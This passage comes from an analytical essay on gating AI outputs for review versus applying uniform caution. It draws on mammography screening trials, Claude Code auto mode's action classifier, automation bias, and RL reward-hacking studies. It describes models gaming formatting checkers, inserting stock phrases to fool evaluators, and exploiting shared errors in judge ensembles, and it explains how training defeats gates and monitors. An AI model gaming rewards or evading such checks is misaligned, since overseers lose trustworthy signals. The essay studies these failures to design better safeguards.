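| Reviewers marked relevant | 250,000 | 225,000 |
| Reviewers marked irrelevant | 750,000 | 300,000 |
| Nobody reviewed | 4,000,000 | 80,000 |

The calculated share of relevant documents found is $250{,}000/(250{,}000+80{,}000)$, or 76%, when only the unreviewed group is tested, but $225{,}000/605{,}000$, or 37%, when all three groups are checked. Two American courts have rejected plans to sample only the unreviewed documents and required samples from all three groups.

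The same applies to a gate for AI outputs. If reviewers in the first example recognised only 80% of the errors that the gate sent them, they would let 240 through, leaving 1,040 errors instead of 800. An audit of only the unflagged outputs would not find those 240.

### Cancers found after screening

Breast cancer screening gives unusually good data on missed cases because many missed cancers eventually cause symptoms. Doctors call a cancer diagnosed between screening rounds an interval cancer.

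Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, scored 117,709 past mammography examinations from Norway with two versions of the same commercial software. Two radiologists had read each examination at the time without AI. The software gives a score from 1 to 10, where 10 means high risk and 1 to 7 means low risk.

| | Older version | Newer version |
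|---|---|---|
| Examinations with a score of 10 | 10.1% | 10.7% |
| Cancers found at screening with a score of 10 | 87.1% | 93.5% |
| Interval cancers with a score of 10 | 45.0% | 44.5% |
| Cancers found at screening with a low score | 32 of 737 | 10 of 737 |
| Interval cancers with a low score | 61 of 200 | 67 of 200 |

With a score of 10 as the gate, the older version captures 87% of cancers if we count only those that radiologists found, but 78% if we also count interval cancers. This is an example of the selective labels problem, because a hospital that recorded only the cancers found at screening would overestimate the gate's capture rate.

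The update also caught more of the cancers that radiologists were already finding, but no more of the ones they missed. This could happen if most of the cancers in the training data were found at screening. But some interval cancers were probably invisible or not yet present at screening, and no software could have flagged those.

With the older version, the low-scoring group contained 93 of the 937 cancers, about a tenth. Of the examinations in that group, 99.9% belonged to women without a diagnosed cancer, but this figure makes low scores look safer than they are, because the same was true of 99.2% of all examinations.

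Larsen and colleagues applied the scores only retrospectively. The MASAI trial in Sweden used AI scores to decide whether one or two radiologists would read each examination, and the AI also marked suspicious areas for them. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports on nearly 106,000 women, whom the trial randomly assigned to this system or to the usual two readers.

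Women screened with AI had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000, compared with 1.76 for women screened without it. The ratio is 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the trial doesn't show that AI reduced interval cancers. It does rule out an increase of 20% or more, the limit set for the trial. Screening with AI also found a larger share of the cancers (80.5% against 73.8%) with the same rate of false alarms.

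This trial is the best evidence here that targeted review can work at scale, because it counted missed cancers as well as detected ones. But a radiologist still read every examination, so the trial tested reducing caution on low-risk cases, not removing it. The marks on suspicious areas may also have compensated for the loss of the second reader.

In a Spanish trial described in AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, no radiologist read about two-thirds of the examinations under the AI strategy. Detection rose by 15%, but the share of women called back for more tests also rose by nearly 15%. The trial also ran standard reading on the same examinations, which is a good way to audit a system that decides which cases people review before relying on it. However, this comparison can't reveal cancers that both strategies missed, which become known only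 if they appear later.

### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, originally asked users to approve many of its actions, and they approved 93% of the requests. In auto mode, a classifier reviews actions instead and blocks those that look dangerous or go beyond what the user authorised. A quick first stage flags anything doubtful, and a slower second stage rechecks the flagged actions.

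Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for the first stage alone and for both stages together.

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Dangerous actions missed (52 real actions) | Attempts to leak data missed (1,000 artificial cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage cuts false alarms by a factor of about 20, but it also lets through more than twice as many dangerous actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly classed the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as authorised by the user. A request to clean up some code, for instance, doesn't authorise overwriting its history. A detector of unfamiliar inputs probably wouldn't help with these errors, because neither the request nor the command is unusual.

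The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between roughly 10% and 30%. Those cases come from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so they exclude dangerous actions that nobody noticed. If the classifier tends to overlook the same actions as people do, the true miss rate is higher. Some actions, such as edits to files inside the project, never reach the classifier.

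The number of dangerous actions that get through depends on how often the agent attempts them, as well as on the miss rate. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, a 17% miss rate would let through 170 dangerous actions per million.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a later experiment comparing auto mode with human approval. Each of 1,053 paid testers was asked to approve a clearly dangerous command while working on coding tasks. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89%. Testers refused about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

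Planting a dangerous command solves the selective labels problem because the researchers know the right answer whatever the tester does. But the testers weren't working on their own projects, and might have been more careful if they had been. Anthropic also has an interest in the result.

People refused only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, or 5%, compared with 15% of the commands it blocked. Adding these reviewers behind auto mode's classifier would have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Two safeguards that each miss a tenth of errors would together miss one in 100 if their mistakes were independent, but a developer shouldn't assume independence.

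Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence. It covers only sessions that Anthropic's safety system had already flagged. Among these, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. The comparison leaves out harm in unflagged sessions, and it could mislead if the system detects harm better in one mode than in the other.

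### Attention to unflagged cases

The arithmetic so far treats the number of errors in unflagged cases as fixed. But people who know that a gate exists may look less closely at what it doesn't flag, in which case the gate itself increases the number of errors that get through.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this with a simulated flight task in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Eighty students watched gauges and a map while keeping a moving target in line, and had to respond to 100 events. Half had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid failed to announce six events and recommended the wrong response to another six. Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, gives detailed results.

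Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it did not announce, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aided students knew that the aid was imperfect and that their other instruments were always right. They also underestimated the aid, believing that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. Warning people that a gate can miss things is therefore not enough to make them check.

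However, the aided students did better overall, with 88.7 correct responses out of 100, compared with 83.7 for the unaided students. They gained about 11 correct responses on the 88 events where the aid was right and lost about six on the 12 where it was wrong. But if a missed unannounced event did ten times as much harm as any other error, the students would have been better off without the aid.

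Alberdi (2009) argues that several different mechanisms produce such misses, so the word "over-reliance" can mislead, and that more training or new procedures won't address all of them.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) provides newer evidence from radiologists at work in Germany. The study covers software that tags examinations as normal when it detects nothing suspicious. Its safety net prompts radiologists to look again if they dismiss an examination that the software rated highly suspicious. Radiologists using the software spent 43% less time on examinations tagged normal than on the others.

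Radiologists found 20 cancers among 154,891 examinations that the software tagged normal, or 0.13 per 1,000. The software also scored examinations that radiologists read without it. Among the 107,164 of these that it would have tagged normal, radiologists found 25 cancers, or 0.23 per 1,000. The lower rate may mean that the tag made radiologists overlook some cancers. But radiologists could see the tag in their worklist before choosing which software to use, so the two groups may have differed from the start, and 45 cancers are too few for a firm comparison.

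Even if the tag caused the whole difference, it would account for about 16 missed cancers, while the safety net led radiologists to 204 cancers they had first dismissed. On these figures, the software helped far more than it harmed. However, cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed will appear only in the follow-up over the next two or three years.

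## Whether targeted caution can replace uniform caution

A developer with a good gate might drop the uniform safeguard and leave unflagged inputs alone. This would avoid the main drawback of uniform caution, which is that it holds back good behaviour along with bad. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, standard worst-case pessimism did worse than PPO, a common training algorithm that has no such pessimism. Uniform treatment can also give unreliable scores too much influence, and Pan and colleagues blame some reward hacking on the way GRPO treats all rewards alike.

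The argument for replacing uniform caution with targeted caution has four premises: reward errors are concentrated in part of the inputs, the detector finds that part, it still does so after training has changed the policy, and the most harmful errors occur where the reward signal is uncertain.

### Are the errors concentrated and detectable?

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* argues that policies over-optimise where the reward is most uncertain. Some failures fit this account. In the edge-of-reach experiment with a moving point, correcting the values of 0.4% of states solved the whole problem.

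A reward that leaves something out can be wrong on almost any input. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) studied programs that check whether a response obeys a formatting rule. One prompt required exactly five numbers. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a large language model, answered "No. 0 1 2 3 4" and passed. Three language-model judges gave this answer 2 out of 10 for quality, and gave 9.33 to the model's answer to the same request without the rule.

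Training on such checks made the problem worse. Across five model set-ups, the share of rules obeyed rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, while average quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96. Quality fell in every set-up, despite a small KL penalty. An uncertainty gate would not have flagged anything, because the checking program returns the same correct result for the five numbers every time. The error is treating that result as a measure of the whole answer.

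Ensembles have a related blind spot, which *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* describes mathematically. Suppose $J$ judges have errors with variance $\sigma^2$ and an average correlation of $\rho$. If the judges have no separate offsets for each prompt, then

$$\text{variance of the average score's error}=\sigma^2\Big(\frac1J+\frac{J-1}{J}\rho\Big),\qquad \text{expected disagreement}=\sigma^2\,\frac{J-1}{J}(1-\rho).$$

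With ten judges and $\sigma^2=1$, the ensemble's error variance is 0.1 and the disagreement between judges is 0.9 if their errors are independent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the error variance is about nine times higher, at 0.91, but the disagreement is ten times lower, at 0.09, which makes the ensemble look more certain even though it is less accurate.

Adding more judges doesn't reveal an error that all of them share. Each judge's score is the response's true quality plus that judge's error, so if we raise the quality and lower every error by the same amount, all the scores stay the same. We therefore can't tell from the scores alone whether a response is good or every judge overrates it. To tell, we need outside evidence about quality or an assumption about the errors.

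### What training does to a gate

A detector that works well on the starting policy's responses may, like the reward model itself, fail on a trained policy's responses. Training also reinforces high-scoring responses, so if a gate penalises some errors and misses others, training favours the errors that the gate misses.

Suppose the reference policy gives a certain wrong response with probability 0.001. The reward models all agree that this response is 2 points better than the others, which have equal scores, and $\beta=0.25$. Under the best KL-penalised policy, its probability is

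$$\frac{0.001\,e^{2/0.25}}{0.999+0.001\,e^{2/0.25}}=\frac{2.98}{3.98}\approx 0.75.$$

Training raises the wrong response's probability from one in 1,000 to three in four, and the gate never triggers because the reward models don't disagree. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* derives the general result that the damage from a faulty proxy depends exponentially on the reward error divided by $\beta$. Here, training multiplies the response's odds by 2,981, and halving $\beta$ would square that factor.

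If a second error is just as common and just as overrated, but the gate detects it and penalises it by 2 points, the gate captures half of the errors before training. After training, the detected error makes up about 0.03% of responses and the missed one still makes up 75%, so the capture rate falls to about 0.03% even though the detector hasn't changed.

The share of flagged responses can be just as misleading. Suppose the gate initially flags 10% of responses and subtracts half a point from each, and all responses would otherwise score the same. Training lowers the flagged share to 1.5%, which is a real improvement if the flagged responses were worse. If the reference policy can also produce the confidently wrong response from the first example, training lowers the flagged share further, to 0.3%. A developer watching only that share would prefer this second policy, even though the wrong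 response makes up 77% of its output.

These figures describe the best policy under the objective, which real training may not reach. *Theoretical Limits* found that PPO and GRPO gained much less reward than the theoretical maximum for the same KL divergence. Also, with eight samples per prompt, the wrong response would appear in only about one of every 125 visits to that prompt. The danger is greatest when the same trick works on many prompts, because it then comes up often in training.

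### Experiments with shared errors

In 2023, Eisenstein and colleagues measured how much training amplified five habits that every member of their ensemble rewarded. About 8% of the helpful-assistant answers in the preference data were lists, but training against the ensemble raised this to roughly half. Models trained for overall summary quality wrote summaries that were twice as long and copied about twice as much from the original post. Models trained for factuality left numbers out of their summaries.

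Their explanation is that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses, but underestimate it far from the training data. A policy can move to a region where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way. The reward models did disagree more on average during training, so a gate would probably have caught some errors. The models were also small by today's standards, and differed only in their random seeds and samples of pretraining text. A more varied ensemble might have done better.

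In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on grade-school maths without giving it the answers. The reward was the log-probability an evaluator assigned to "Yes" when asked whether the solution was correct. When the model acted as its own evaluator, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost matching training on the true answers.

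When training continued, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to write phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the verdicts of four evaluators from different model families, including the model itself. The reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy still collapsed late in training. The model had found reasoning templates that most of the evaluators accepted. The experiment did not penalise disagreement among the evaluators, so such a penalty might have helped.

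A policy can also exploit the detector directly. Yoon and colleagues wanted to reward responses that would be likely answers to the request without the formatting rule. A simple bonus for likelihood encouraged repeated phrases, which are very predictable. Their method, CALIF, instead sets a likelihood range for each prompt, using two responses the model wrote before reward training, one with the rule and one without. A response that passes at least one check gets a small bonus if its likelihood falls inside the range. If its likelihood is above the range, it gets no reward.

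CALIF kept average quality at 4.59, slightly above the starting level, while the share of rules obeyed rose to 34.6%. Ordinary training on the checks raised that share to 44.9%, but some of the extra passes were poor answers. On prompts where the model failed before training and passed afterwards, quality fell by 2.05 points with ordinary training and by 0.28 with CALIF. A detector can therefore remain reliable under training if it is designed so that the model gains no reward by pushing the measurement to an extreme.

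Ono and colleagues provide some further evidence that detectors can keep working during training. The correlation between SignCert-PO's radius and how well an advantage's sign survives random changes to the reward model stayed stable throughout training. However, this correlation measures whether the radius still predicts the proxy's sensitivity to such changes, and a proxy can be insensitive to them and still be wrong. They checked the radius against the gold model's signs only on the starting policy's responses.

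Targeted caution is much safer when nobody trains the system against the gate that decides where to apply it. A gate for medical scans has to handle scans from new machines and new patients, but the scans don't adapt to avoid review. Even so, the Swedish screening trial kept a uniform safeguard by having at least one radiologist read every examination.

### Stakes and uncertainty

The most harmful errors may not be the most uncertain ones, as in the earlier example of confident errors in drug doses. Training can also make minor errors important by making them common. Suppose one error does ten times as much harm as another each time it occurs, but the gate keeps it to 0.1% of responses, while the lesser error goes undetected and grows to 75%. The lesser error then does 75 times as much harm in total. A list of high-stakes topics can help, but applying extra caution to every input on those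 topics is still uniform caution within them.

### What a KL penalty can limit

A KL penalty can be applied without identifying the reward's errors, so it works even on errors that no detector finds. But it limits how far the policy can move without correcting the reward, so a larger $\beta$ also slows improvement where the reward is reliable.

The table shows this trade-off. The middle column covers the wrong response from the example. The last column covers a good response to another prompt. The reference policy gives this good response 10% of the time, and the reward model correctly scores it 1 point above the rest.

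| Safeguard | Probability of the wrong response | Probability of the good response |
|---|---|---|
| $\beta=0.25$ | 75% | 86% |
| $\beta=0.5$ | 5% | 45% |
| $\beta=1$ | 0.7% | 23% |
| $\beta=0.25$ and a 2-point penalty, gate fires | 0.1% | 86% |
| $\beta=0.25$ and a 2-point penalty, gate doesn't fire | 75% | 86% |

A gate is clearly better than a larger $\beta$ if it catches the error, but it adds nothing if it doesn't. The larger $\beta$ helps in either case, but loses much of the improvement on the other prompt.

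A strict limit on KL divergence gives a stronger assurance. If the divergence on a prompt can't exceed 0.02, a response that starts with a probability of 0.1% can't rise above about 1.2%, whatever its score. The policy in the example has a divergence of 4.6. However, training usually controls the average over prompts, and an average of 0.02 would allow a divergence of 4.6 on one prompt in 230. The limits used in practice are also far looser. In Ono and colleagues' main experiment, ordinary training reached its best gold reward at a divergence of about 100.

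### Heavy-tailed errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a KL penalty can fail even when the policy hardly changes. This can happen if the reward errors have a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of an error shrinks more slowly than any exponential as the error grows. The policy can then raise its average reward by making extremely overrated responses slightly more likely.

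For example, suppose the proxy reward exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^3$ for any $t$ above 1, and the extreme values are all errors. Responses that score above 10 make up 0.1% of the reference policy's output. Raising their share to 10% increases the average reward by more than 1 point, with a KL divergence of about 0.37. Raising the share of responses that score above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in 1,000 also increases the average by more than 1 point, but with a divergence of only 0.013. By favoring even more extreme responses, the policy can achieve a similar gain with a divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

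This policy gains almost nothing in true reward, because it behaves as before 99.9% of the time. If the rewards were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a divergence of 0.013 could raise the average by only about 0.16. Capping the reward prevents the problem, as Kwa and colleagues note, but a cap can distort the goal. For instance, a trading system with capped rewards would ignore the difference between a large loss and a ruinous one.

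The theorem shows that such policies exist but does not show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. The scores of sampled text mostly looked light-tailed, and a search for high-scoring strings of tokens found only very improbable ones. A policy that used the best string 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of possible text, and newer reward models may behave differently.

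Light-tailed errors are reassuring only if they are also independent of true quality. In that case, Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit, provided that quality itself has no upper limit. But they also give an example where optimisation fails even though the errors are light-tailed and average to zero. In this example, scores are noisy for responses of middling quality and exact for all others. The highest scores then go almost entirely to middling responses with large positive errors, so further optimisation can't raise quality above the middling range. A gate that recognised the noisy scores could help here in a way that a KL penalty can't.

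### Pessimism's Paradox

Uniform caution might even increase reward hacking. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on fixed preference data at three levels of $\beta$. They used direct preference optimisation, which learns from the comparisons without a separate reward model. They then trained each version further against an ensemble of three small reward models and tracked that version's true accuracy on grade-school maths.

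Sahoo and colleagues measure hacking by dividing the proxy reward and the true reward by their starting values, subtracting the true from the proxy, and adding up the positive differences over the run. The total was 31.1 at $\beta=0.31$, 43.0 at $\beta=1.0$ and 145.8 at $\beta=2.38$. They argue that strong conservatism narrows the range of responses, which leaves the policy in a region where the reward models disagree and are easy to exploit.

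The evidence for this is weak. There are only three settings, with one total for each, and three numbers would be in increasing order by chance one time in six. The proposed cause is a change in entropy, a measure of how varied the policy's output is, but entropy was between about 0.81 and 0.82 at all three settings. The theory is also inconsistent, because entropy falls as $\beta$ rises according to the main text but rises according to the proof in the appendix. The conclusion attributes the result to responses outside the reward models' training data, but the measured distance from that data fell as $\beta$ rose.

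The experiment doesn't isolate offline conservatism either, because the second-stage penalty also grew with $\beta$. The hacking measure has problems too. The difference was negative for most of each run, which by the paper's definition means that the true reward had grown more than the proxy. In the least conservative run it reached about −3 million, probably because the calculation divided by a starting accuracy close to zero. The total ignores all of these negative values.

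A conservative starting point may still be harmful in some cases. Testing this would require more settings, repeated runs and a fixed penalty in the second stage. The paper gives little reason to abandon uniform penalties, but caution in one stage of training doesn't guarantee safety in the next.

### A uniform floor with targeted caution on top

Since a gate and a uniform penalty fail on different errors, a developer can combine them by applying a modest KL penalty everywhere and using the gate to add caution where the reward looks doubtful. The KL penalty limits errors that the gate misses, and the gate allows the KL penalty to be smaller. Coste and colleagues needed a KL coefficient only a twentieth as large with ensemble penalties as with a single reward model. The coefficient can't be arbitrarily small, since gold reward collapsed under SignCert-PO at $\beta=0.001$.

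To choose the floor, a developer can decide how large an undetected error it should withstand. Suppose a bad response has a reference probability $p$ and the proxy scores it $g$ points above the rest. To keep its probability below $s$, where $s$ is larger than $p$, the penalty needs

$$\beta\ \ge\ \frac{g}{\ln\dfrac{s(1-p)}{(1-s)\,p}}.$$

With $g=2$, $p=0.001$ and $s=5\%$, this gives $\beta\approx0.5$. Keeping the response's probability below 1% would take $\beta\approx0.87$. The developer has to guess how large the error is, but not where it occurs. If errors are heavy-tailed, no guess is safe, so the floor works best with a cap on the reward, which limits $g$.

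A minimum penalty on every prompt slows improvement on all of them, as the table showed. Some methods omit it. Wang and colleagues' method, for example, adds no explicit KL penalty, but it still uses the policy's drift from the reference to set the level of caution. Its best result is also a peak score, so achieving it in practice requires knowing when to stop training. NEUBAY has no penalty either, but it usually did worse than conservative methods on narrow data.

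### Random audits during training

Random audits provide evidence that is independent of the scores. They are also good at catching a policy that has learned to evade a gate, because successful evasion makes an error common. In the example, finding the wrong response before training would take about 1,000 samples on average. After it has grown to 75% of the responses to that prompt, one or two samples are usually enough. If the trick works on only 1% of prompts, an audit of 300 random outputs would still find at least one case about 90% of the time. A drop in the share of outputs flagged is therefore much more reassuring if the error rate in random audits is falling too.

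Audits can also change what the policy learns. Rentschler and Roberts repeated their maths experiment but showed the evaluator the correct answer on some prompts. Accuracy stayed stable during long training when the evaluator saw answers on 10% of prompts, and declined only slightly when it saw them on 1%.

It is surprising that 1% was nearly enough. Suppose a stock phrase gains $g$ in reward on an unchecked prompt and loses $L$ on a checked one. If a share $a$ of prompts is checked, the phrase stops paying when

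$$aL>(1-a)\,g.$$

At 10%, the loss must be more than 9 times the gain, and at 1% more than 99 times. Such ratios may be realistic here because the reward is the log-probability of a "Yes". Persuading an evaluator that is already nearly sure adds very little, while the reward becomes hugely negative when a "Yes" is almost impossible. With an ordinary score from 1 to 5, 1% might not be enough. The result also comes from one small model and problems with known answers.

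In open-ended tasks, the audit needs a trustworthy judge. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* shows that random errors in a single stronger judge look exactly like an error shared by the whole ensemble. If the shared error has a variance of 0.1 and the stronger judge's own error has a variance of 0.3, the audit would estimate the shared variance at 0.4. Comparing the ensemble with two outside judges removes this bias if their errors are independent, which might be roughly true of an exact checker and a person, but it requires two outside judgments of each audited output.

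### Refreshing the detector

A developer can also update the detector on the policy's latest responses as the policy changes. This addresses the shift in what the policy writes, but only if the update includes new information about quality. Rentschler and Roberts found little difference between an evaluator that kept learning with the policy and a frozen copy of the original. In their long run, the policy still exploited the evaluator that kept learning.

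New labels on current responses are more useful because they can train the reward model not to treat a stock phrase as a sign that an answer is correct. But labeling takes reviewers' time, and one round is unlikely to be enough because the policy may then exploit another error. Between rounds, a minimum level of caution applied everywhere limits how much an undetected error can affect the policy.

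Refreshing can disable some detectors. Suppose the wrong response has grown to 75% of the policy's output. If the developer then refits a distance-based detector's reference set to that output, the wrong response becomes the norm and correct answers look unusual. Recalibrating a quantile threshold on each batch causes a milder problem, because the flagged share stays at 10% however much the policy has changed. The developer can avoid both problems by updating the reward model with new labels while keeping the reference set fixed. The developer could also measure how far the policy has drifted by keeping a copy of the original detector with a fixed threshold.
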